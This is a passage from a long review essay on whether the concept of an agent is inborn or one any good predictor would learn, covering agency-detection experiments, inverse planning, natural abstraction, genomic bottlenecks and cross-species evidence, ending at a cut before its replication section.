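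Neither the pictures nor the music made people more likely to report a walker, and participants generally leaned towards saying nobody was there. In the experiment with moving shapes, participants leaned slightly towards seeing intention. Horror music did not change this bias (c), but it made them worse at telling intentional movement from other movement (d′).

The strongest threat was a dark basement in virtual reality, which people explored while listening for voices in white noise. They rated their anxiety at 2.82 out of 5, compared with 1.80 in a virtual desert, but did not hear more voices. When the noise was louder, they were more inclined to say there was no voice. The hypothesis predicts the opposite when evidence is ambiguous.

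One weakness is that the threats were unrelated to the agents. Someone who has just seen a picture of a snake has no particular reason to expect a person among the dots. In one experiment, the threatening pictures also made people no more anxious than the comparison pictures, which included dirty toilets and cockroaches.

Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, varied whether participants believed the agents themselves were a threat. Participants spent five minutes in a foggy virtual forest and pressed a button whenever they noticed one of the "beings" that supposedly lived there. The experimenters told one group that the beings were hostile and the other that they were neutral. The forest contained no beings, so every press was a false alarm.

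The analysis covered 199 people, and 65% of them pressed the button at least once. Most reports were of sounds, and some participants realised that they had heard their own virtual footsteps. The group expecting hostile beings pressed 4.9 times on average and the other group 3.1 times, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.060). A further test could not rule out an effect large enough to matter, so the result is inconclusive. More anxious people pressed more often (a correlation of 0.24), but they reported their anxiety after leaving the forest, so the imagined beings may have made them anxious.

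Szymanek and colleagues also mention two earlier sets of studies, published in 2015 and 2021, that did find more agency detection under threat. The evidence is therefore mixed, and any effect of threat is probably modest.

### Expecting an agent

Andersen thinks the false alarms come from expectations, not from a special device. He starts from predictive coding, a theory in which the brain predicts its sensory input and corrects the predictions when they are wrong. The brain judges each possible cause by how well it explains the evidence and how likely it was to begin with. When the evidence is poor, that initial likelihood has more influence. Someone whose foot hits something in the dark will probably take it for a snake in a snake pit and a stone in a quarry. On this account, mistakes about agents are not a special kind of mistake, so people who expect tumbleweed should also see more of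 it in a fog. Andersen suggested testing this in virtual reality.

He finds some support in experiments with the "God helmet", which the neuroscientist Michael Persinger said could make most people sense an invisible presence by using weak magnetic fields. Pehr Granqvist and his colleagues borrowed the equipment and found that switching the helmet on made no difference. Some participants reported strange experiences whether it was on or off, and more suggestible people reported more of them.

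The most recent direct test is *I see moving people* (Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol, 2026). Seventy-four people looked for a walker among moving dots. The experimenters told some of them that 75% of the films contained a walker and told the others 25%, though the true figure was always 50%. Those told 75% were more willing to report a walker, and the standardised difference between the groups grew from 0.79 with the fewest distracting dots to 1.55 with the most. The effect was absent in the 26 people who guessed the purpose of the study early on, so the others were probably not just trying to please the experimenters. They may still have relied on the stated percentage when they could not see clearly.

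Adding distracting dots also made people more likely to miss walkers than to imagine them. Szymanek and colleagues regard this as strong evidence against a hair-trigger device. It counts against the constant habit Guthrie describes, because that habit should have appeared here too. It is less damaging to the error-management argument, because a miss in these experiments was no worse than a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and a person who adjusts to the situation has no reason to favour false alarms. A better test would make misses worse than false alarms, then check whether people set a lower threshold for agents than for equally dangerous non-agents, such as falling rocks.

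Andersen's account does not obviously predict the drift towards "no" either. If people rely more on their expectations when the evidence is poor, those who expected 75% should have moved towards "yes". Perhaps people treat not seeing a figure as evidence that there isn't one.

The two explanations are also more compatible than they appear in the debate. A high prior probability of an agent and serious harm from missing one both reduce the evidence someone needs before reacting, so we can't tell from a lenient criterion alone which is responsible. Evolution could also have supplied the prior. Szymanek and colleagues considered an inborn "hyperprior" when they designed the forest experiment, which would raise the estimated probability of an agent when it might be dangerous, but they concluded that their results gave too little reason to adopt it. Sasaki and Cohen (2019), in *Explaining agency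 detection within a domain-specific, culturally attuned model*, replied to Andersen by proposing that a system specifically for agents could also be sensitive to culture.

### From a noise in the woods to a god

Van Leeuwen and van Elk, in *Seeking the Supernatural* (2019), make a broader case against using the hypothesis to explain religion. They point out that different parts of the brain respond to faces, bodies, voices and biological motion, so there is no single device for detecting agents. They accept that these systems are sensitive and prone to false alarms, but they mainly doubt the step from a false alarm to a belief. If somebody throws you a snake that you know is rubber, you may flinch, but you won't believe it is real. And a vague feeling that someone is nearby has none of the detail of a belief about, say, the mother of Jesus.

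The experiments that Van Leeuwen and van Elk review give little support to the idea that false alarms cause belief. They know of no study that made people more religious by showing them pairs of eyes or other signs of an agent, though several research groups have tried. Many of these studies were unpublished, and they suspect that there are more. In six other experiments, thinking about God, angels or devils did not make people detect more agents. The reliability of this kind of priming is in doubt, so all of these failures are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

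Comparisons between believers and sceptics are less consistent. Some studies found that people who believe in the paranormal see more faces in objects or more intention in random movement. However, *Perceptual Biases in Relation to Paranormal and Conspiracy Beliefs* reports an experiment in which people at a paranormal fair classified blurred pictures as faces or houses. Believers showed no bias towards faces, while sceptics showed a bias towards houses. Neither the forest experiment nor the 2026 study found a direct link between supernatural beliefs and false alarms, although few people in the forest experiment were religious. Even where a link exists, it could be because belief leads people to report agents.

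Van Leeuwen and van Elk think belief often comes first. People learn from their culture that God or the spirits exist, and then look for situations in which they might feel a presence, such as prayer in a dimly lit church. The feeling gives them a more personal belief, for instance that God has visited them. This account fits the strong effect of a religious upbringing, which the original hypothesis does not explain. Barrett had moved partway towards this view by 2008, when he and Jonathan Lanman wrote that false alarms encourage and spread beliefs but are not directly responsible for them.

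The hypothesis now competes with other theories of religion, including the motivation-based account in *Belief as explanation* (Willard and Russell-Wilks, 2025). But the hypothesis remains influential. *Between moral judgment and randomness*, an article from June 2026, still presents it as a central concept in the field.

### Infants and chicks

Adults have spent their lives among other people, so even a clear bias in adults could be learned rather than inborn. The infant experiments were not designed to measure how much evidence infants need before they treat something as an agent, but they don't suggest that infants need very little. Twelve-month-olds ignored the turns of the faceless furry object when it did not respond to them, although it could easily have been an animal. Infants do attribute goals to boxes and discs, which are not agents, but mostly when experimenters have made them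 behave like agents.

Chicks respond to a wider range of things, but the danger from predators cannot explain their behaviour. They approach a walking cat as readily as a walking hen, whereas an animal biased towards avoiding predators should run from both. For a newly hatched chick, the worse mistake may be failing to find its mother. The same formula would then favour a lenient detector, but the chick would approach possible agents instead of fleeing them.

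## The case that any good predictor would find the concept

An agent detector is useful only if there are agents to detect, and the world contains many. Every animal has to find food and avoid being eaten. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* describes the view that organisms in general are agents as a central topic in the philosophy of biology. The argument that "agent" is a natural concept starts from how common agents are. A learner can predict such a world more accurately and with less computation if it works out what things are trying to achieve, so it should arrive at the concept whether or not it has an inborn agent detector.

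### Goals outlast movements

In his AXRP interview, Wentworth illustrates the advantage with E. coli. If you drop a sugar cube into a tray of these bacteria, they soon converge on it. Each bacterium has about 4,400 genes, and a simulation of all its chemistry would be too complicated for anyone to grasp. But biologists understand quite well what the bacteria do, because they think of them as agents that collect information and pursue goals. Wentworth thinks an intuition this useful must reflect something in the world that mathematics could describe.

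His natural abstraction hypothesis ties natural concepts to the information that matters far away from its source. In support, he has proved what he calls the telephone theorem, which applies to worlds like ours, where things directly affect only what is near them. In such a world, noise wipes out all information over a long distance except what passes almost perfectly from each place to the next.

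A goal seems to be information that lasts. When a mouse crosses a field to its nest, its exact path soon stops mattering, but its destination still matters because the mouse is now there. If the mouse had started from another corner of the field, it would have taken a different path to the same nest. Wentworth expects "agent" to turn out to be a clean mathematical concept, more like "information" than like "water bottle". But he also said in the interview that his mathematics did not yet cover which learners would form the abstractions. The theorem makes it plausible that goals are worth tracking, but it doesn't prove that any particular learner will track them.

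### Counting the bits

We can measure how useful a goal is for prediction by counting the bits needed to record a creature's movements. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and picking out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits. Suppose a creature lives on a 13-by-13 grid and its goal is the centre square. On each of ten occasions, it starts in one of the four corners and takes one of the shortest paths to the centre, which is 12 moves long. The reader of the record already knows each starting corner.

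The simplest record lists every move. A move can be up, down, left or right, which takes 2 bits:

10 × 12 × 2 = 240 bits

A better record begins each occasion with the pair of directions the creature used, such as up and right. There are four such pairs, so this takes 2 bits, and each move then takes only 1:

10 × (2 + 12) = 140 bits

The third record states the goal once. The grid has 169 squares, so this takes 7.4 bits. The reader can work out from the goal that the creature must make six horizontal and six vertical moves, and in which directions. There are 924 ways to order them, so it takes 9.85 bits to say which path the creature took:

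7.4 + 10 × 9.85 ≈ 106 bits

Part of this saving has little to do with goals. The second record wastes bits by allowing for paths with, say, ten moves up and two to the right. Recording once how many of the 12 moves are horizontal would avoid this and take 3.7 bits. The table includes this improved version and totals for a creature that always starts from the same corner, so the record needs to include the directions only once.

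| What the record states | Same corner every time | Corners vary |
|---|---|---|
| Every move | 240 | 240 |
| Directions, then each move | 122 | 140 |
| Directions and number of moves in each, then the path | 104 | 122 |
| Goal, then the path | 106 | 106 |

If the creature always starts from the same corner, describing its goal gives no advantage, because "six up and six right" describes its movement equally well in slightly fewer bits. The goal becomes the better description when the starting points vary, because it stays the same even though the directions change.

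With only four corners, however, a list of four habits, one for each corner, would be nearly as good as the goal. The list would take 8 bits and bring the total to about 110. If the creature could start from any square, each new starting square would add up to 7.4 bits to the list and nothing to the goal. After ten different squares, the list would take up to 74 bits, while the goal would still take 7.4.

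Anyone who knows the creature's goal can also predict what it will do from a starting square that isn't on the list. The model in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) infers an agent's goal from its movements in a simple animated world, then uses that goal to predict what the agent will do in a new situation or when the obstacles change.

### What it costs to plan

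The calculation assumes that the reader of the third record already knows how to find the shortest paths to a goal. A learner without this ability has to acquire it. Suppose the rules for planning a route take 1,000 bits to write down. Over ten different starting squares, recording the goal saves about 67 bits compared with the list of habits, so a learner that watched only one creature this briefly would do better with the list. Because the same rules work for every creature, the total savings would exceed 1,000 bits after 15 such creatures. The argument therefore holds only if agents are common as well as predictable.

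A learner that pursues its own goals may already have the rules that connect goals to actions. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposes that people work out others' goals by running in reverse the same mental process they use to plan their own actions.

Thane Ruthenis gives a reason to expect such machinery in *Agency As a Natural Abstraction*, which also draws on Wentworth's work. An AI system trained on 1,000 games with different rules could learn separate tricks for each game, but these would take up a lot of memory and have only winning in common. Training should therefore favour a single general ability to work out which actions lead to winning under any set of rules. Ruthenis concludes that any sufficiently powerful AI will be an optimiser, meaning a system that chooses actions for their outcomes.

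This is a claim about what a learner becomes, and it doesn't directly imply that the learner will recognize other agents. Ruthenis also calls the argument speculative. But if it is right, a system that can handle many different tasks has a planner, and only needs to apply it in reverse, from actions to goals, to recognize other agents.

Ruthenis also discusses a case that limits the argument. Researchers trained a network to play CoinRun, a game in which the player must get past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The rules stayed the same while the layout changed between levels. The network learned to pick out the coins, enemies and buzzsaws, but the researchers could interpret little else that it had learned. Ruthenis infers that a learner acquires only the natural abstractions its task requires. By the same reasoning, a learner that always sees the same few agents doing the same few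 things might never need the concept of an agent.

### Working back from actions to goals

The grid example assumed that somebody already knew the goal. A learner has to infer it from the movements, which is what Baker and colleagues mean by inverse planning. They use Bayes' rule, in which the sign ∝ means "is proportional to":

probability of the goal given the actions ∝ probability of the actions given the goal × prior probability of the goal

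The probability of the actions depends on the surroundings as well as the goal, since a move that would be wasted on open ground can be useful when a wall is in the way.

Suppose there is food six squares to the right of a creature and six squares up, and water six squares to its right. The creature moves closer to its goal 90% of the time and wastes its move the other 10%, picking at random between equally good moves. If it wants the food, right and up both bring it closer, so each has a probability of 45%. If it wants the water, right has a probability of 90% and each of the other three directions 3.3%. An observer starts out thinking the two goals are equally likely, then sees the creature go right, right again and then up.

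| Goal | Prior | Probability of right, right, up | Prior × probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.5 | 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.091 | 0.046 | 77% |
| Water | 0.5 | 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.033 = 0.027 | 0.014 | 23% |

After the first two moves, the odds favoured water by four to one. The move up reversed this because a creature that wanted the water would have wasted a step by making it. If the observer had known that the creature was usually thirsty, and had therefore started out thinking water four times as likely as food, the same three moves would have left water slightly ahead, at 54%. If a wall had blocked the direct way to the water, so that the creature had to climb over it, the move up would not have favoured food. Baker and colleagues took this dependence on obstacles from the teleological stance that Gergely and Csibra attribute to infants.

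They tested the equation on adults in three experiments. In the first, 16 people watched dots move through a simple maze with three marked places, and rated how likely each place was to be the dot's goal. In the second, another 16 saw the whole path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw a dot make several journeys and then predicted its route from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between people's judgements and those of four models:

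| What the model assumes | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| One goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal is whatever the dot last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last model is a simple rule that uses only the latest movement, and in the first two experiments it did almost as well as the best planning model. It went wrong when the evidence came from earlier movements. When a dot went around a wall instead of through a gap in it, people thought one place was nearly twice as likely to be the goal as another, because a dot heading for the second place would have used the gap. The simple rule gave the two places about the same probability.

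In the third experiment, some dots detoured through the same square wherever they started. People concluded that these dots wanted to stop there, and became more confident with each further journey. As in the grid example, the hidden goal was worth inferring because the starting points varied.

The experiments show that adults' judgments about goals are much like those inverse planning predicts, but they don't show how a learner acquires the concept. Baker and colleagues told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, so participants didn't have to decide whether the dots were agents. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the method to shapes that push objects and get in each other's way.

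### Telling an agent from a device

Before it can look for a thing's goal, a learner has to decide whether the thing has one. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, applied Bayes' rule to this question too. They describe a "device" by a rule that turns inputs into outputs and an "agent" by what it is trying to achieve. If the two are equally likely to begin with, then

probability of an agent = A ÷ (A + D)

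where A is the probability of the behaviour if the thing is an agent, and D its probability if the thing is a device.

They explain the idea with three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict that a thrown stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that a stone wants to reach the ground wouldn't explain that path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature". AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, includes a network that chooses moves without looking ahead. A full description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

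Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. A device could respond only to its last move and whatever was in front of it, which still allowed about 100 trillion rules. The method classed some movements as an agent's and others as a device's. A triangle could change its goal and still count as an agent if it did so rarely. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds.

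They also note that if the method ignores the computation planning requires, everything may start to look like an agent. For one version of the method, they suggest a correction that treats goals as more complex to state.

By this standard, E. coli may be closer to the thermostat than to AlphaGo. As Wentworth describes it, the bacterium keeps swimming while the sugar concentration is rising, and otherwise stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. That short rule predicts both that the bacteria will reach the sugar and the wandering routes they will take, which the goal alone does not predict. An observer with a good microscope might therefore describe bacteria as devices, and keep the concept of an agent for things whose rules are too long to write down.

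### What the observer can sense and needs

A concept that saves one observer effort may be useless to another. A predictor with unlimited computing power could predict a mouse's behavior by tracking every particle in it, and would not need to consider what the mouse wanted. A predictor that could see only still pictures would have trouble telling a live mouse from a stuffed one.

Wentworth's interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a similar problem. He imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that the abstractions depend on which direction you follow the information. He regards each as a real feature of one region of the world, just as a gear's speed of rotation is a feature of the gear. But then two observers can both form natural abstractions and still not share them.

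Observers also need different information. *Natural abstraction*, a post on LessWrong, starts from the fact that anything smaller than its surroundings has to represent many states of the world with fewer states of its own. Every learner therefore has to discard some information, and it is an open question when learners with different goals would keep the same information.

One reply is that very different goals often require the same knowledge. Whatever an animal eats, it does better if it can predict its predators, its rivals and perhaps its prey, all of which are agents. Many active animals would therefore probably benefit from the concept, as would a machine that has to predict human affairs. The argument gives no reason to expect the concept in a barnacle, which can do very little about what it predicts.

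### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic difficulty in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that an observer must make four choices, which together they call a reference frame, before deciding whether something is an agent. These are where the thing ends and its surroundings begin, and what counts as causing its own actions, pursuing a goal, and adapting. For instance, a person with a stick might end at the hand or at the tip of the stick.

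Goals are the most troublesome of the four. We can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as wanting 20 degrees, and a rock as wanting to roll downhill. Any behaviour is also rational for something that values every outcome equally, so behaviour alone can never prove that a thing has a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a particular model fits a particular system. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good, so a search for cheese looks the same as aimless wandering. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) likewise treats goals and beliefs as a perspective an observer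 may choose to take, not as an inherent property of the system.

Counting bits helps us reject goals that add no predictive power. "It values every outcome equally" fits any behaviour and so predicts none, and the record of the creature on the grid would still take 240 bits. "It wants 20 degrees" is no shorter than "it always chooses 20 degrees". Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible way to choose a frame, but they leave open which way is best. Interventions such as feeding the mouse first, or offering it seeds as well as cheese, would also make its goal less ambiguous.

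A concept can depend on a frame of reference without being arbitrary. Speed does, yet observers who know one another's frames agree about it. "Agent" could be natural in a similar way if good predictors tend to choose similar frames. They have a common reason to, since they all aim for short and accurate predictions, but this doesn't guarantee agreement. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer to their own question depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently it can apply each kind of description. Observers should rarely disagree about whether a mouse is an agent, though they might never reach agreement about a thermostat.

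A natural concept also doesn't need a sharp boundary. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures the degree to which we can see a system as pursuing a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard explain that a mouse that moves at random gets the lowest score, and one that always makes the uniquely best move gets the highest.

### Many small rules

A predictor might also do well without any general concept. It could learn that hands go to objects, dogs go to food and cars stay on roads, and store each as a separate rule. The success of the simple rule in Baker and colleagues' first two experiments shows how well a crude shortcut can work.

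Perhaps "agent" is only a loose name for such a collection. In *Agency is not a natural kind*, SJ Beard compares agency to personal identity as the philosopher Derek Parfit understood it. On this view, talk of agency is a convenient summary of many other facts about how a system makes decisions. A reader of the post commented that the word has different senses in AI, ethics, finance and psychology, and that something can be an agent in one sense but not another.

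But the separate rules all describe a thing reaching some outcome by a route that suits the obstacles, and a learner with limited memory can save space by storing this pattern once. How much it saves depends on the variety of things it meets. If each separate rule, such as one for hands or one for dogs, takes 50 bits and the general planning rules take 1,000, the general rules take less space only when there are more than 20 kinds of agent. They are worth storing for fewer kinds if circumstances keep changing, because a rule that hands go to objects doesn't predict how a hand will get round a new barrier or what a box will do.

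The claim that any good predictor would find the concept is therefore too strong. A predictor that sees only a few kinds of agent in familiar situations can manage with a few rules, and such rules may be all that a newly hatched chick needs to find its mother. The argument is much more convincing for a learner that has limited memory and keeps meeting unfamiliar agents in unfamiliar places.

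## What would tell these views apart

A chick may hatch with a concept that no machine would ever form, and a machine may form a concept that every child has to learn. "Inborn" is about how an individual came to have a concept, whereas "natural" is about which other learners would form it too. A concept that isn't natural is contingent, meaning that it depends on the particular history or needs of those who have it. All four combinations occur:

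| | Natural | Contingent |
|---|---|---|
| Inborn | An object that still exists when hidden | A bitter taste |
| Learned | Tree | Tuesday |

Chicks hatched in the dark seem to have an inborn expectation that hidden objects continue to exist, which would help almost any learner that tracks moving things. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, gives the dislike of bitter tastes as an example of something innate. But "bitter" groups substances by their effect on a tongue, so a learner that doesn't eat has no reason to form the category. Children have to learn both "tree" and "Tuesday". Other learners could notice trees for themselves, but Tuesday exists only because people divide time into weeks. A program trained on human writing will learn about Tuesdays too, so finding a concept in such a program doesn't show that the concept is natural.

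Carruthers describes the philosopher Paul Griffiths's complaint that the word "innate" conflates three ideas: that a trait develops in the same way in many environments, that every member of the species has it, and that evolution favoured it. The dislike of bitter tastes could meet all three conditions even if "bitter" is not a natural concept.

### Evolution as a learner

An inborn concept may still reflect something real about the world, because evolution resembles learning. *How Can Evolution Learn?* (Watson and Szathmáry, 2016) discusses formal links between natural selection and learning, both of which build up knowledge through many small adjustments. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes the genome as "a compressed encoding of ancestral experiences". If animals that expected others to pursue goals left more descendants over millions of generations, their inborn expectation reflects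 a real regularity.

The genome's small size strengthens this argument. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that the human genome holds about 10⁹ bits, while a full list of the connections in the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵. The genome must therefore contain general rules for wiring the brain, and these rules should favour patterns that recur.

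They tested this with a small artificial network, the "genome", which generated the connections of a network 322 times its size. The larger network recognised 94% of handwritten digits before any training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained one. But the same genome slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. In a deeper network trained on photographs of things like cars and cats, passing on the first two layers helped with learning to read house numbers, while passing on the last two made it harder. A compressed genome can thus record both features that many tasks share and categories that suit only one.

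### Survival and accuracy

Natural selection also rewards survival, not accuracy for its own sake. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman concludes that evolution generally gives animals useful fictions. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) explains his idea with a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. The frog loses nothing if very fresh and very salty pools look the same to it, since both are bad for its eggs. In simulations by Hoffman and his colleagues, perception of this kind consistently beat perception that tracked the true quantity. "Agent" might be a similar fiction, covering whatever a particular animal benefits from following or running from.

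Berke and colleagues point out that the frog may also want to eat larvae that live in fresh water, and then it does need to tell the pools apart. In their simulations, perception became more accurate as the number of independent goals increased. They assume that an animal's perception doesn't change with its current goal, which seems reasonable, since a stick looks much the same whether you want to burn it or fight with it. Martínez's *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* also offers counterexamples to Hoffman's argument.

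*When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) presents a small model with four equally likely states, which we can think of as things that are large or small and moving or still. One animal sees only size. Another sees movement, but sees size only in moving things. The second animal has more information (1.5 bits compared with 1), yet it judges size correctly only 75% of the time, while the first is always right. If both animals must also judge movement, the second is always right and the first is right half the time. Averaged over the two tasks, the second is right 87.5% of the time and the first 75%.

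An animal that only needs to recognise its mother could evolve a category that is useful for nothing else, but one that hunts, flees, competes and cooperates has many uses for knowing what others are trying to reach. If an animal attributes goals in all these situations, and to unfamiliar things, that is better evidence of a natural concept than success in one situation.

### Inborn because it is hard to learn

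Evolution might also build in a concept because individuals couldn't learn it in time. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) studies an artificial agent that repeatedly chooses between two options. One always gives zero reward, and the other gives an unpredictable reward whose average changes from one lifetime to the next but tends to be negative. The agent can try the second option to find out whether it is worth choosing, or never try it.

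Their mathematics shows that never trying the second option is best in two situations. In one, its average reward varies so little between lifetimes that it is almost never worth choosing. In the other, its rewards are so erratic that learning about them would leave the agent too little of its life to use what it had learned. Networks trained over many simulated lifetimes arrived at much the same strategies, and longer lifetimes favoured learning.

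If goal attribution is inborn because it takes too long to learn, that counts against the claim that any learner would find it. How strongly it counts depends on how long the learning would take. A chick has a few days to find its mother, whereas a machine can be trained on years of video, so the machine may be able to learn a concept that the chick could not learn in time.

Evolution can also build in something easy to learn if early mistakes are deadly. Shuvaev and colleagues use a simple model of survival:

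chance of surviving a step = 1 − danger × share of wrong decisions

Suppose the danger, meaning the chance that a wrong decision is fatal, is 0.1. One kind of animal is born making 94% of its decisions correctly, and another only 10%. If neither learns anything, 94% of the first kind and 39% of the second are still alive after ten decisions. The inborn ability is a great advantage even if all the survivors would eventually have learned the same thing.

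Some inborn knowledge could not come from observation. In *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005) accept that selection favours ideas that reflect the world, but argue that an animal cannot learn what to value by observing it. The same infant is offspring to one animal, food to another and a host to a parasite. In *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024) found that newly hatched chicks approach red and large objects. The chicks could not have learned that they should approach these objects just by looking at them.

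Another animal's goal, by contrast, affects where that animal goes, so an observer can infer the goal from its movements. The argument from values therefore supports an inborn attraction to agents much better than an inborn concept of agent, and most chick experiments measure attraction.

### What a genome can specify

The alignment researcher Alex Turner doubts that a genome could specify many abstract concepts. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner (2022) assumes that the cortex begins with more or less random connections and learns its model of the world from experience. If so, a concept such as death has no predictable location in the brain, and the genome can't specify a circuit that responds whenever someone thinks about death. The retina does have a predictable location, so the genome can specify a circuit attached to it, and a crude face detector could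 therefore be inborn.

Concepts may always form in the same places relative to one another, which would give the genome a way to find them. Turner objects that people blind from birth have very differently organised brains but still care about other people. After one discussion, he gave an 8% probability that the genome directly detects several such thoughts, and he later lowered it to 3%.

Several readers suggested ways around the problem. The genome might store the equivalent of a few pictures of a tree, then connect a circuit to whichever cells respond to them most strongly. It might rely on older circuits, such as those for hunger, whose signals the cortex learns to predict. Or it might use a rough stand-in for the concept, like the simple detector that starts imprinting. Turner thinks schemes like the tree pictures could work in theory but rarely would in practice. He doesn't consider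 imprinting an exception, because the detector responds to things the chick senses directly.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2026) proposes a more detailed version of the stand-in. Inborn circuits in the brainstem respond to the sight, sound or smell of other members of the species, with some false alarms and misses. Other circuits learn which patterns in the cortex predict these responses, so that eventually just thinking of a person triggers them. Byrnes adds that the brainstem forces attention onto whatever set it off. Otherwise, someone daydreaming about a singer when a spider appeared might learn to fear the singer.

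These proposals favour the view that only simple detectors are inborn and that infants learn the rest. A comment on *Intro to brain-like AGI safety*, an earlier series by Byrnes, suggests that children could learn much of what an agent is by noticing things that move in ways simple physics doesn't predict. The proposals also give some indirect support to the idea that "agent" is a natural concept, because a crude signal can attach to a learned concept only if brains reliably form that concept, even from quite different experiences.

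Turner shows how hard it would be for a genome to find a concept inside a learned model. This is less damaging to Spelke's theory than it may appear, because she proposes an inborn system that doesn't have to be found there. The digit network had working categories before it learned anything. Judging whether a detour is necessary is much harder than recognising a digit, because it requires information about objects, distances and obstacles. But if the systems that supply this information are also inborn, as Spelke thinks, the genome could specify the connections between them.

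### Counting independent lineages

Comparing species is one way to find out whether a concept is natural, but the number of species matters less than how many times the ability arose. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a lineage has goal attribution with probability 0.8 if the concept is natural and 0.4 if it is contingent. The first figure is below 1 because some animals have no use for the concept. Each independent lineage with the ability then doubles the odds that the concept is natural:

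new odds = old odds × (0.8 ÷ 0.4)

Finding the ability in four lineages that evolved it independently multiplies the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If four species inherited it from one ancestor, it arose once, so the odds only double. Finding a lineage without the ability multiplies the odds by 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or one third. The table assumes the two possibilities start out equally likely.

| What researchers find | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the concept is natural |
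|---|---|---|
| Four independent lineages have the ability | 16 | 94% |
| Four species inherited it from one ancestor | 2 | 67% |
| Three of four independent lineages have it | 2.7 | 73% |
| Four independent lineages pass an unreliable test | 3.8 | 79% |

The unreliable test in the last row gives a positive result for 80% of lineages that attribute goals and 30% of those that don't, perhaps because some animals respond to animacy cues instead. The probability of a positive result is then 0.70 if the concept is natural and 0.50 if it is contingent. Each positive result therefore multiplies the odds in favor of a natural concept by only 1.4, and four of them are weaker evidence than two from a test that makes no errors.

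It isn't clear that chicks and human infants should count as two lineages. *Chicken Models for Studying the Ontogenetic Origin of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* notes that the forebrains of birds and mammals develop from the same anatomical starting point. Spelke suggests that the agent system arose in a distant ancestor of humans, birds and fish. If she is right, all three would count as little more than one lineage. They would count for slightly more than one because each could have lost the ability but didn't.

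The most informative species would differ from humans in way of life as well as ancestry. Unrelated animals might all have evolved the same contingent concept of an agent because they all depend on their parents.

### What each view predicts

If newly hatched animals expected agents to act efficiently before they had seen anything move, it would be hard to argue that infants must learn about goals. If many kinds of neural network learned to predict efficient action after being trained only on predicting ordinary video, that would support the view that "agent" is a natural concept, though it wouldn't show how infants acquire it. Evidence from visual cortex is less direct, because a brain could distinguish animals from objects without representing goals.

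Someone who thinks the concept is both inborn and natural would accept the predictions in two rows of the table, except the prediction that the concept is hard for a network to learn, because an inborn concept doesn't have to be hard to learn.

| View | Replication | Distant species | Visual cortex | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inborn concept of agent | Goal attribution replicates in young infants, even without training | Inexperienced young of related species attribute goals | Responses to goals appear early, whatever the agent looks like | Networks without a built-in principle of efficiency struggle to match infants |
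| Only motion detectors inborn | Preferences for animacy cues replicate in newborns and chicks; goal attribution comes later | Newborns of many species prefer such cues without expecting efficient action | Responses to movement come first, and categories of animals form later | A simple motion detector helps a network learn what animals look like |
| Goals learned from experience | Goal attribution is stronger in infants with more relevant experience | Animals attribute goals only after acting or watching others | The organisation depends on what the individual has seen and done | Networks with experience like an infant's learn to expect efficient action |
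| Bias towards false alarms | People and animals need less evidence of an agent when a miss would be worse | The bias varies with the dangers each species faces | Ambiguous things produce responses like those to animals | A bias appears when training penalises misses more than false alarms |
| "Agent" is a natural concept | Goal attribution appears reliably, but at no particular age | Active animals in unrelated lineages attribute goals | Different species, and networks too, divide things up in similar ways | Many kinds of network learn about goals without human labels |

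## Whether the infant findings replicate

Experiments that measure infants' looking typically test about 25 infants, who are easily distracted. Researchers are also more likely to publish an experiment that worked than one that didn't. Some of the infant results could therefore be flukes. Psychologists have checked by pooling data from old experiments and repeating experiments, in one case in 37 laboratories.

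### The pooled looking times

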